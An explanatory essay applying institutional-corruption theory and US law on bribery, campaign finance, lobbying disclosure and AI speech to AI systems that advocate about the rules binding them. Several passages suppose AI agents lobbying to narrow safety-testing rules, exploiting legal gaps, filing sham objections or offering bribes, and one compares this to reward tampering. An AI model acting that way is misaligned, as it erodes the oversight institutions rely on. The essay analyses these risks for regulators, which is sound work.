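# Institutional corruption and AI advocacy about law: telling lawful persuasion from corrupting a constraint

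## What institutional corruption means, and why the question arises for AI

Institutional corruption is influence that undermines an institution's purpose or its legitimate procedures while also giving the institution something it needs. The influence is often legal, and the people who exert or accept it often have no corrupt motive. Political theorists have worked on the idea since the 1990s, mainly to explain what goes wrong when members of the US Congress take campaign money and do favours for donors. Other scholars have applied it to drug companies, universities, banks and the press. The idea now bears on laws about artificial intelligence because AI systems can write, target and send advocacy about those laws, for a human client or on their own initiative, and some of the laws limit what the same systems may do.

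Suppose a small government office administers a rule that requires AI developers to let outside experts test a new model before release. One developer wants the rule to cover fewer of its models. It could pay the official who drafts the rule a $50,000 bribe. Or it could have its AI system prepare clear briefings on every technical question, answer the staff at any hour and supply draft text, all of it free, lawful and on the public record. The office has five staff and no money for engineers, so it accepts the help. Two years later, nobody there can assess a model without the developer's briefings, and successive revisions have narrowed the rule to roughly what the bribe would have bought.

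### Individual and institutional corruption

The bribe is individual corruption, because an official trades a favour for personal gain. The campaign may be institutional corruption. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, drew this distinction and defines both terms in *Two Concepts of Corruption* (2013). In individual corruption, the benefit does nothing for the institution, and the circumstances reveal a quid pro quo, an exchange of something of value for an official act. In institutional corruption, the benefit is directly useful to the institution's work, and the institution systematically serves the benefactor under conditions that tend to undermine its own procedures.

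The $50,000 is easy to classify under that definition because it helps only the official. The briefings are harder to classify because they gave the office technical help that a well-run office would want. Whether the office has also been doing the developer a service, under conditions that damage its rulemaking, depends on facts missing from the example, such as whether the staff could check the briefings or get others elsewhere.

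Thompson's own model case follows the same pattern. Charles Keating, a property developer and savings-and-loan owner, gave generously to the election campaigns of five US senators and later wanted their help to stop a regulator from seizing the assets of one of his companies. The senators intervened. The money had gone to their campaigns, not into their pockets, and legislators are supposed to raise campaign funds and help constituents. Thompson objected to the combination of these two activities, each of which was part of the senators' job.

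Individual corruption can be legal, so legality does not separate it from institutional corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Corruption* points out that before 1977 US companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts, and those bribes were still corrupt. The entry also objects that "individual" seems an odd label for widespread bribery. Some police stations in parts of India operate as little more than extortion agencies, and bribery on that scale damages an institution as badly as any system of campaign finance. The objection to the word is fair, but Thompson uses it to describe the gain and the motive, not how far the damage spreads. Someone who has found a bribe can act on it without settling this question.

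In a later review of the field, Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, gives three marks of the institutional kind.

Institutional corruption benefits the institution while undermining it, so a remedy has to replace the benefit. Stopping a bribe takes away nothing the office needs, but stopping the briefings leaves five people to handle a technical rule without engineers, and a reformer has to find that help somewhere else. Thompson makes the same point about medicine and accounting. Drug research needs funding, though it need not come directly from drug companies, and an auditor should not depend entirely on fees from a company it audits.

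Institutional corruption does not require a corrupt motive. The official who accepts the briefings may want a better rule, and the developer's staff may sincerely think the present one is too broad. This is useful where AI is involved, because lawyers and philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have intentions at all. A regulator can apply a test that does not depend on motive without settling that dispute.

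Institutional corruption also occurs outside government. Thompson's examples include universities, museums and news organisations. A private laboratory that tests AI models for a regulator could come to rely on the developers whose models it tests, as the office in the earlier example did.

These marks help explain why people miss institutional corruption. The conduct is so close to ordinary duty that those involved look like, and usually are, respectable officials doing their jobs. Thompson also holds that institutional corruption usually does more harm than individual corruption, because bribery in advanced societies tends to consist of isolated acts. The Indian police stations show how little that judgement would hold in other countries.

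### Four theorists, four damaged values

The main theorists agree on most of this but differ over which value the corruption damages. Thompson thinks it damages the democratic process, because private interests gain influence without going through its procedures. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, thinks it damages the US Constitution, which he reads as making Congress dependent on the people alone. Mark Warren, a political theorist, puts equality first, arguing that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake. Seumas Miller, a philosopher, starts from individual autonomy, meaning the basic needs and rights that institutions exist to protect.

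Miller is stricter than Thompson or Lessig about individual responsibility. He counts an act as institutional corruption only if it undermines, or is of a type that tends to undermine, an institution's processes or purpose or the character of someone who holds a role in it. Someone must also be responsible. Either the person who did the damage used an institutional role to do it and foresaw, or should have foreseen, the result, or the role-holder whom the act corrupted could have avoided being corrupted. Where nobody meets that condition, Miller calls the damage "corrosion". His example is a court system that gradually loses funding over decades. The magistrates' decisions get worse, but the change is too slow and scattered for anyone to notice or prevent. If the magistrates did notice, could obtain more money and chose to do nothing, the corrosion might become corruption.

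In the invented office, a slow loss of judgement that nobody could have detected would be corrosion on Miller's account. It starts to look like corruption once a staff member reports it and the head of the office dismisses the report. Miller's theory also assumes that only human beings have minds and moral agency, so an AI system could cause the damage but could not be culpable. Thompson replies that the practices he has in mind rarely involve slow decay. They have immediate effects, and the people involved may know about those effects but have reason to see the practice as legitimate, if flawed. For a regulator, Miller's distinction seems most useful for deciding whom to blame, since an office that can no longer judge a model for itself needs repair whether the loss is called corrosion or corruption.

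### Law-following AI and its difficulty

The question matters especially for AI because of a proposal to keep capable systems in check by designing them to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert, should be designed to obey a broad set of laws even when a user or a task would favour breaking them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their user loyally and treat the law as a list of risks. A henchman may behave well most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break the law when the benefit outweighs the risk, whereas a law-following agent will refuse. They prefer law to values that a company picks for itself largely because they think no other single source of values has as much legitimacy in a republic. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues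 (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field of work that uses law to guide AI, and attribute law's advantage to a lawmaking process that is, ideally, transparent and publicly accountable. They treat obedience to law as a minimum standard of good behaviour, to which developers should add other safeguards.

An AI system can obey every law and still lawfully help to change those laws. For example, it can comply with the testing rule while drafting briefings that help to narrow it. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this problem in their list of open questions. They say that an agent predicting how a court would rule should not count on its own power to bribe a judge, hide evidence or talk the president into a pardon. They also worry that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find gaps in the law and exploit them before lawmakers can close them.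 Lobbying to keep a gap open would go slightly further, and a duty to obey the law does not rule it out.

If AI-driven advocacy diverts a legislature from its purpose, the resulting statute may no longer have the public origin that justified building it into an AI system. The system would still obey the law, even though the reason for wanting it to was gone. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, anticipates AI agents that write and enforce law as well as obey it, and calls the attempt to steer them by such law "dizzyingly circular". Some of this has begun on a small scale. A Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally.

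People who work on AI safety may recognise a resemblance to reward tampering, in which an AI system changes the signal used to judge its work instead of doing the work. For example, it might interfere with its trainers' feedback or with the code that computes its score.

*Reward tampering* differs from *reward gaming*, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes as exploiting a mistake in how someone specified the reward while leaving the scoring process alone. In law, gaming resembles exploiting a gap in a statute, while tampering resembles getting the statute changed. The parallel is closer in a hypothetical case from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer works out that it can design its own update, one that always awards the maximum score. In the legal version, a legislature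 takes the place of the manufacturer and a safety rule takes the place of the score.

The comparison has a weak point, though. Nobody who builds a reward signal wants the system to edit it, whereas democratic legislatures expect the people and companies under a law to argue about that law. The comparison is a good reason to look harder at such advocacy, but it cannot show that the advocacy is corrupt.

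### Two rules that are too simple

A regulator might hope to avoid all this with a plain rule, and two are on offer.

One is that all lawful advocacy is fine. This test is predictable, easy to apply and keeps officials from policing speech they dislike, but it fails when the law doesn't cover the influence that does the damage, which is often the case. The US Supreme Court currently takes corruption to mean quid pro quo exchange, as Thompson notes, so the briefing campaign would not count however helpless the office became. Lobbying can also change the laws on lobbying and disclosure, so an AI system that can help loosen a safety rule can also help loosen the rules that a legality test would use to judge its advocacy.

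The other is that all AI advocacy is corrupt, at least when it concerns AI. This would condemn much that lawmaking needs. Kolt and colleagues say that writing to legislators and commenting on proposed regulations help make law publicly accountable. A patients' group with no lobbyist, or a resident writing in a second language, can do both better with an AI system's help. A ban would hurt them most, since a large company could hire people instead. Some safety rules are also flawed. Suppose the testing rule measures the wrong thing, and a developer's AI system finds the error and proves it with data the office can check. Correcting the rule would benefit both the developer and the office.

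Corrupting a constraint therefore means changing or weakening it by diverting the institution that makes or enforces it from its purpose. A constraint here is any law, regulation or official decision that limits what an AI system or its developer may do. Relaxing a rule because of sound evidence is not corruption under this definition, but writing a stricter rule is corruption if a captured office does it to harm its patron's rival.

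Each case therefore has to be judged separately. The questions come in this order partly because a clear breach of law can make the later ones unnecessary, and partly because nobody can say that an institution has strayed from its purpose before saying what that purpose is.

1. Does existing law already forbid the influence?
2. What is the institution for, and on whom should it depend?
3. Does the influence work by giving officials reasons relevant to the decision?
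4. Has the institution come to depend on the advocate?
5. Who is really speaking, and does the process shut out people whom it claims to include?
6. Does the rule bind the AI system that is arguing about it?

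## First check: does existing law already forbid the influence?

If the developer in the earlier example bribes the official, a prosecutor can act without any theory of institutional corruption. The first check finds cases like this, which don't need the later checks. Other breaches of the law may do the institution no harm. For example, a company that registers its lobbyist a month late has broken a disclosure rule, but the lobbyist's arguments may be sound. The late registration should go to whoever enforces the filing rules, and the later checks should go ahead as usual.

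In US law, the main example here, rules on bribery, campaign finance and lobbying disclosure cover different kinds of influence. The First Amendment limits how far legislators can extend these rules because it protects free speech and the right to petition the government.

### Bribes, and gifts that come afterwards

Federal law makes it a crime to corruptly offer a federal official anything of value in order to influence an official act. *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) settled much of what "official act" means. While Bob McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife took more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted the state's universities to test his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's convictions, holding that an official act is a decision or action on a specific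 matter involving a formal exercise of government power, such as a lawsuit or an agency ruling. Setting up a meeting doesn't qualify by itself, but pressing another official to make such a decision does, as does advising an official who the adviser knows will rely on the advice to make one.

On that reading, paying the official $50,000 to narrow the testing rule is bribery. Paying the same sum for an hour with the head of the office is not federal bribery unless the official also agrees to press the developer's case. Rules on gifts and outside pay would probably still forbid it.

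In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the federal statute on bribing state and local officials covers bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards paid after the act without an earlier agreement. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought about $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from a local dealer, which later paid him $13,000. He said the money was for consulting. A separate statute still forbids gratuities to federal officials. If the official worked for a federal agency, the developer would commit a federal crime by sending her $50,000 as thanks once the narrower rule came out, even with no earlier deal. If she worked for a state agency, the answer would depend mostly on state law. States write a good deal of US law on AI, so this gap could matter.

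An AI agent makes intent harder to prove. If it offers an official money without its developer's knowledge, a prosecutor may find nobody at the company with a corrupt purpose. An official who knowingly trades a decision for the money still commits bribery, so the exchange fails this check even if the agent proposed it.

The free briefings pass this check because the official gets nothing for herself. If she had asked for free AI services for her private business in return for a narrower draft, those services would be a bribe.

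### How the Supreme Court narrowed "corruption"

US courts have debated the meaning of corruption longest in campaign finance cases. These cases bear directly on AI law because AI companies now spend money on elections. They also limit what Congress could do about influence short of bribery.

The modern campaign finance rules followed the Watergate scandal. The Nixon administration had decided not to raise milk subsidies, then changed its mind after dairy producers reaffirmed a $2 million pledge to the president's campaign. Congress responded in 1974 with limits on contributions and spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the $1,000 limit on what one person could give a candidate, because large gifts create a risk of corruption or the appearance of it. It struck down limits on what people spend on their own political speech and refused to let the government restrict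 some voices so that others carry more weight.

For a time the Court accepted a wider idea of corruption. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), it upheld a ban on corporate election spending because of the distorting effect of corporate wealth, a concern close to that of institutional corruption theorists. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) overruled *Austin*. The majority held that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt, even when a corporation pays, and that influence over officials or access to them is not corruption.

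*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) struck down the cap on one donor's total giving to federal candidates and parties, which was $123,200 for 2013–14. The controlling opinion held that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption and its appearance. *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) then removed a $250,000 cap on how much money raised after an election a campaign could use to repay the candidate's loans to it. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Sen. Ted Cruz in campaign finance case* (2022) reported that the majority thought the cap discouraged candidates from paying for their own speech. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that such donations go into the pocket of someone who has already won. In Thompson's terms, that is closer to individual corruption than an ordinary campaign gift is, so the narrowing has affected individual as well as institutional corruption.

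The latest step is *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* (*NRSC v. FEC*), decided on 30 June 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down, 6–3, the federal caps on what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates, for example on an advertisement planned with the campaign. It also overturned *Colorado II*, a 2001 precedent that had upheld the caps. They ranged from $65,300 for most House candidates to about $32 million for a presidential candidate. Two Republican committees and two candidates, including JD Vance, had sued in 2022. The government stopped defending the caps, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend them, and Democratic Party committees joined the defense.

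Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion rejected "undue influence" as a reason for limiting campaign money. He wrote that gratitude, access and ingratiation do not count as corruption, and that a party's influence over its own candidates is ordinary politics. He accepted that the government may stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. But the law already guarded against this with contribution limits, disclosure, and a rule against "earmarking", which treats money that a donor directs to a candidate through a party as a gift to the candidate. Most states largely let parties coordinate freely, and he found no evidence that this had led to corruption.

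Kagan's dissent traced how a donor's money can reach a candidate through the party. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 across the primary and general elections. The same donor can write one cheque for $551,300 to a joint fund, which pays $10,000 to each of 50 state parties, $44,300 to the national party and $7,000 to the candidate. State parties often pass their share to the national party within days. Before the ruling, the national party could put very little of that money towards the candidate's own bills. Now it can pay for the candidate's advertising, rent and catering. The donor's effective limit has risen almost eighty-fold, and nobody has to earmark the money.

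Kavanaugh replied that a donor's hope about where the money will end up is not a corrupt exchange. That is true, but Kagan worried that a candidate could promise a favour in return for a cheque to the fund. Bribery law forbids such a promise, though someone would have to prove it was made. The clean record in the states gives the majority some support, though secret deals rarely leave evidence. Campaigns have adapted quickly. Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* quotes a party memo that advises candidates to let the Republican senatorial committee pay for things such as polling and data modelling.

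The wider idea of corruption had less support in this case than the vote suggests. Kagan argued throughout her dissent about quid pro quo deals. She did not defend the caps as a check on undue influence, and said that *Colorado II* had mentioned that phrase only in passing. Her dissent works within current precedent, so it is weak evidence of what she would prefer, but none of the nine justices argued that reliance on donors is itself a reason to limit their money.

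These rulings cover laws that restrict campaign money. They do not set the meaning of "corruption" in an internal ethics code or require an agency to accept free help.

### Petitioning the government, and the sham exception

A second body of law protects people who ask the government for something, even for selfish reasons. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads under antitrust law. The railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt trucking, and had passed off much of it as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even where the advocate wants to ruin a competitor and hides who is speaking. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying executive officials, and *California Motor Transport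 v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) extended it to petitioning courts and agencies. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. It is no defence to bribery, and it may not protect deliberate falsehoods in a formal proceeding.

The doctrine has an exception for shams, where someone uses a government process to harm another party and does not care about the outcome. For lawsuits, *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set a two-part test. The suit must be so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and the person bringing it must be trying to hurt a competitor through the process itself.

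Suppose a developer's AI agent files 400 baseless objections to a rival's application for a testing licence, and the rival spends a year answering them. The filings are probably a sham. If the developer wants to win and a reasonable lawyer might have filed the objections, they probably aren't a sham, however much work they make for the agency. Filing 400 objections used to take lawyers a great deal of time. AI removes most of that work but doesn't change the legal test. The same developer's campaign for a weaker testing rule would almost certainly keep its legal protection, because the developer really does want the weaker rule.

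### Who registers when an AI agent lobbies?

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires many paid lobbyists to register and file reports, but it does not restrict what they argue. The definitions here follow the U.S. Code's *§ 1601. Findings*. A "lobbying contact" is a communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations or contracts. A "lobbyist" is someone a client pays for services that include more than one such contact and who, over a three-month period, spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. Research and planning count towards the 20 per cent if they are done to support lobbying contacts.

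An AI agent is very unlikely to be an "individual". The Act uses the word separately from corporations and other organisations, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because patent law requires an inventor to be an individual, meaning a human being. So the agent does not register. Its developer might have to, but only if one of the developer's employees qualifies as a lobbyist.

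The money thresholds matter only if someone counts as a lobbyist. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt from registering if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client, one who makes lobbying contacts but spends 15 per cent of her time on lobbying, and another who spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

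An AI agent can produce the same result on a larger scale. An employee who works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them (30 per cent) lobbying Congress counts as a lobbyist. Suppose her company then gives her an agent that does the research and drafting, so that she spends only four hours a week checking and sending its messages but sends 2,000 a quarter instead of 50. She no longer counts as a lobbyist, because lobbying takes up only 10 per cent of her time.

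| Arrangement | Is anyone a "lobbyist"? | Must the company register? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee lobbies for 12 of 40 hours; company spends $40,000 a quarter | Yes | Yes, within 45 days |
| Employee lobbies for 12 of 40 hours; company spends $12,000 a quarter | Yes | No, spending is below $16,000 |
| Employee sends the agent's drafts, taking 4 of 40 hours; company spends $40,000 | No | No |
| Agent writes and sends everything; company spends $40,000 | Probably not | Probably not |
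| Agent lobbies on its own initiative, with no client | No | No |

The fourth row is the least certain. A court might decide that whoever set up the agent "makes" each contact it sends, but that person would still have to spend a fifth of her time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist.

The testing office shows other gaps in the Act. If the office is federal, its five staff are probably career civil servants, and the Act covers only the president, the vice-president, White House staff, senior appointees, some political staff and the highest military ranks. Even if a covered official ran the office, the Act would exempt written comments in a public proceeding and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A developer could therefore make the office dependent on its briefings without filing a form. The Act's definition of lobbying activities also excludes appeals to the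 public to contact legislators. Rules on mass comments belong with the fifth check.

Anyone who knowingly breaks the Act risks a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a corrupt violation can bring five years in prison. Enforcement is slow. GAO, the congressional auditor, reports that from 2015 to 2024 the responsible prosecutors received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports, and about 63 per cent were still pending at the end of 2024. Those referrals concern people who had already registered. The law that requires the audits does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, the group an AI agent seems most likely to enlarge.

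The European Union's Transparency Register defines its scope by the activity rather than by who does it. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it covers organisations and people who try to influence EU policy, with no minimum share of anyone's working time. Position papers and public campaigns count as well as meetings. The register has weaknesses, since it works mainly by making registration a condition of certain meetings and other access, and an AI agent that only sends emails may not need a meeting. Still, it looks like the better design for AI-driven advocacy, because a company remains covered even if an AI agent does all its lobbying.

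### Is AI output protected speech?

Congress could close these gaps by requiring companies to register the AI agents that lobby for them, or it could go further and restrict the messages those agents send. A registration requirement would be easier to defend in court, since the majority in *NRSC v. FEC* relied on disclosure as an alternative to limits on speech. Whether courts would uphold a restriction depends partly on whose speech the messages are.

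People who use AI to make their own political speech have a strong claim to protection. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its election deepfake law against a former state lawmaker and his political committee, in a dispute over mailers that showed candidates holding pride flags. The order protects only those plaintiffs. The judge thought the law probably violated their First Amendment rights, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026).

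The law also protects an AI company's own statements about policy. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes an August 2026 ruling in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic did not want the model used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The judge found that the administration had cut Anthropic off from government work in retaliation for the company's criticism.

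The law is much less settled on text that no person wrote or approved. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, which she blamed on a chatbot. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company argued the First Amendment barred her claims and compared its chatbot to characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway let the case continue in May 2025. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final ruling on the question.

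National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the mother's lawyers argued that speech needs a human who means to express something. They cited an older case in which the court doubted that a talking cat called Blackie had free speech rights, and the company replied that the comparison was misplaced. The comparison does seem weak, because people rely on chatbots for information. Critics of the ruling make the stronger argument, on behalf of listeners. One critic told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that without protection a government could dictate what chatbots output on political questions such as gender and marriage. Even so, a right to receive information may not cover everything an agent does. The free-speech group FIRE, which criticises *Garcia*, accepts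 in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that a system acting in the world may raise different questions from one that answers a query.

A ruling on social media feeds raises another difficulty. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused to block a California law on personalised feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he treated the feeds as a reflection of each user's interests rather than as the platforms' own expression. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that picks the argument each legislator seems most likely to accept, since its messages reflect the recipient more than any view its developer holds. This analogy should not carry much weight, because the ruling is early and concerns a different technology.

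For this check, a regulator should treat an AI agent's advocacy on behalf of a person or company as that person's or company's protected speech. If an agent acts on its own initiative, nobody yet knows how much protection its messages have, and it would be risky to assume they have none.

### What the narrow definition protects, and what it misses

A narrow definition of corruption lets people know in advance what they may do. In *McDonnell* the justices feared that a broad reading of bribery law would deter officials from helping constituents who had once given them something. In *Snyder* the majority worried that about 19 million state and local officials would have to guess which thank-you gifts were crimes. "Undue influence" is vaguer still, and someone in government would have to decide which influence was undue. Officials punished Anthropic, an AI company, for disagreeing with them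 about the use of its model, and a statute against undue influence on AI policy would have given them another way to do it.

Critics answer that a clear rule does little good if it misses most of the harm. Kagan wrote that the Court had left only "a remnant of a remnant" of campaign finance law. Lessig goes further, arguing that the Constitution supports a wider idea of corruption, a claim that belongs with the second check. The example of the testing office supports the critics, because no bribery, campaign finance or antitrust rule forbade the briefings that made the office dependent, and the disclosure law may not even have required anyone to report them.

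Both sides are persuasive because they have different remedies in mind. The case for a narrow definition is strongest when the government wants to fine, ban or prosecute someone for speaking. It is much weaker when an office hires its own engineers or asks for a second opinion on every briefing, since neither step silences anyone. A finding that influence is lawful should therefore limit what a regulator does to the advocate, but not stop the regulator from examining how the influence has affected the institution.

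## Stating what the institution is for and whom it should depend on

Lessig compares institutional corruption to a magnet held close to a compass. The magnet pulls the needle away from magnetic north, and a person who doesn't know where north is won't notice. In the second check, a regulator works out where north is by writing down what the institution is for and whom it should depend on.

### Lessig's definition

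*Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013) describes institutional corruption as "a systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" that undermines an institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve that purpose.

An influence is systemic if it is regular and predictable, and strategic if somebody uses it to produce the deviation. Laziness also makes institutions worse at their jobs, but Lessig leaves it out. The free briefings in the testing office example are systemic because they arrive with every revision of the rule, and strategic if the developer supplies them to get a narrower rule.

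AI makes the strategic element harder to apply. If the office's staff consulted a general-purpose chatbot whose answers happened to favour light regulation, the bias would be systemic, but nobody would be using it. Lessig's example of ideology among judges raises the same difficulty. He counts it as a possible corrupting influence even when no money changes hands, but ideology can sway judgments without anyone using it to do so. A regulator who finds a bias that nobody is exploiting has found a defect worth repairing, though perhaps not corruption in Lessig's sense.

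The words "legal, or even currently ethical" exclude bribery and other familiar kinds of corruption. "Currently" allows for the rules to change once people recognise the harm. Thompson doubts that conduct must be legal to count as institutional corruption, and takes Lessig to mean only that it need not be illegal.

The rest of the definition concerns effects. An influence can weaken an institution without diverting it every time. An ideological court decides most cases as any court would, because they raise no ideological question, and goes wrong only in the rest. Similarly, the testing office could handle routine filings well and fail only on the revisions that matter to the developer, so a random sample of its decisions might not reveal the problem.

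Loss of trust matters when the institution needs trust to do its work. A public health agency achieves little if people don't believe its advice. Lessig distinguishes the public's trust from an institution's trustworthiness, meaning the independent reasons people have to trust it. An office that stopped checking its briefings would become less trustworthy even if the public never found out.

Calling an influence corrupting under Lessig's definition does not imply that it is wrong. The definition applies to the Mafia as well as to the Church. Lessig says the *Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency, since its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, and he thinks the paper was fully justified. A corrupting influence may do more good than harm, or reform may do more harm than it prevents. If a regulator adopts this definition, most readers will probably still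 take the word "corrupt" as an accusation.

### Dependence corruption and Lesterland

Lessig's narrower idea, dependence corruption, grew out of a puzzle about Thompson's theory. *Institutional Corruptions* (Lessig, 2013) describes a union that reliably turns out its members for any candidate who scores at least 90 per cent on its scorecard, and a business association that gives campaign money on the same terms. One politician votes to please the union and another to please the association. Thompson wants legislators to decide on the merits, and both politicians seem to be following power instead. Lessig thinks the two cases differ, and that asking whether the politicians decided on the merits doesn't show how.

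Lessig argues that independence means depending on the right thing. An independent judge depends on the law, so she isn't free to do whatever she likes. For Congress, he cites *Federalist 52*, one of the essays written in 1787–88 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. It describes the House of Representatives as the branch that should be "dependent upon the People alone". Lessig emphasizes "alone". If members also come to depend on someone else whose wishes conflict with the people's, that second dependence corrupts the design.

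He illustrates this with an imaginary country called Lesterland. It resembles the United States, and about 145,000 of its people, or 0.05 per cent, are named Lester. Lesterland holds two elections. Only Lesters and their close relatives, together about 0.25 per cent of the population, can vote in the first. All adult citizens can vote in the second, but a candidate has to do extremely well in the first to stand in it.

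The people of Lesterland have the final say, just as the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* said that American voters do. But every candidate has a strong reason to please the Lesters and to avoid attacking the system that gives them their power. She has to please them subtly, because openly serving the Lesters would put off other voters.

Lessig argues that the United States is Lesterland, with campaign funders in place of Lesters. In 2010, by his figures, 0.26 per cent of Americans gave more than $200 to a congressional campaign, 0.05 per cent gave the maximum to a congressional candidate, and 0.01 per cent gave more than $10,000 in an election cycle. He admits that his choice of 0.05 per cent is arbitrary. Either of the other thresholds would make the group about five times larger or smaller, but it is tiny in every case.

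Lessig thinks the United States is worse than Lesterland in one respect. Lesters are a fixed group drawn from every class, so some might come to treat their vote as a public duty. Funders change from one election to the next, depending on which issues they want settled their way. A company that starts giving money because of an AI bill would be one such funder.

The allegory shows what the system rewards but not how far members of Congress give in to those incentives, which would be evidence for the fourth check. It also depends on the premise that hardly anyone can run a serious campaign without the funders.

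On Lessig's account, a second dependence does no harm if the second group fairly represents the people. A panel of citizens who met to study the issues and then screened the candidates would have great power over Congress, but it might be representative enough to avoid a conflict. Another test is whether any citizen could join the group by choosing to. The union passes because it offers votes, which every adult citizen has, but the business association fails because most people don't have the money. Lessig accepts that a country whose candidates all needed the unions' approval could be corrupt in the same way, but he doesn't think the United States is such a country.

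The same question is useful for AI-driven advocacy. Almost anyone with access to a good AI system can now send an office a competent draft, so relying on outside drafting might become less of a problem. But hardly anyone outside an AI developer has its internal test results. If the office needs those results and can get them only as the developer chooses to present them, it depends on a group that no citizen can join.

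Dependence corruption is a property of the whole system, so nobody can find it by studying one legislator. Once Congress depends on funders, even harmless fundraising is part of the corruption. Lessig blames a member for not trying to change the system that requires her to raise money, rather than for raising it.

### How the answer differs between institutions

Lessig wrote mostly about Congress, but laws on AI also pass through agencies, courts and standards committees, and each should depend on something different. The table gives a plausible starting point for each. A real entry would quote the institution's own statute or charter.

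| Institution | What it is for | What it should depend on | An influence that could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Making law for the public | Its voters | Candidates cannot run without money from AI developers |
| Rulemaking agency | Carrying out a statute | The statute, evidence its staff can check, and elected overseers | Staff cannot assess a model without its developer's help |
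| Court | Deciding disputes under the law | The law and the evidence both sides can contest | Judges rely on a private research tool that one litigant controls |
| Technical standards body | Writing specifications that work | Technical evidence and the people who will rely on the standard | One developer supplies most of the committee's experts |

The same message can be proper in one of these institutions and improper in another. Suppose an AI system honestly surveys a district and reports that 9,000 people there want the testing rule repealed. The district's legislator has good reason to read the report. The agency that administers the rule should consider any costs behind the complaints, but the number of people complaining has no bearing on what the statute requires. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a rule is normally arbitrary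 if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A judge deciding whether the rule is lawful should ignore the survey. A court that based its rulings on such surveys would be corrupt, even though it was doing what the public wanted.

By contrast, if a technical report from the developer's AI system shows that the required test flags harmless models as dangerous, the agency and the standards committee need to know, and a legislator considering an amendment would want to. A judge should receive the report only as evidence that the other side can answer, because a private briefing would divert the court from its purpose even if it were entirely true.

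These entries can leave some disputes open, such as how far an agency should follow an elected president where the statute gives it a choice. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute to say the agency should not follow the company it regulates.

### Is it only an argument about equality?

Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, argues that dependence corruption is really a political equality argument. In US courts this would be a serious weakness, because *Buckley* ruled out equality as a reason to limit political speech. Lessig hopes to avoid the problem by presenting his theory as faithful to the Constitution's original meaning, which should appeal to judges who care about that meaning and are seldom egalitarians.

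Lessig replies to Hasen that an improper dependence could exist in a much more equal country, and Thompson agrees that improper dependence and inequality are distinct wrongs. For example, a country could give all its citizens the same wealth and the same vote, yet let nobody stand for office without a foreign government's approval. Citizens would have equal influence, but the legislature would depend on an outsider. Inequality can also exist without improper dependence. Members of the citizens' panel have far more power than their neighbours, but the legislature may still depend on the people.

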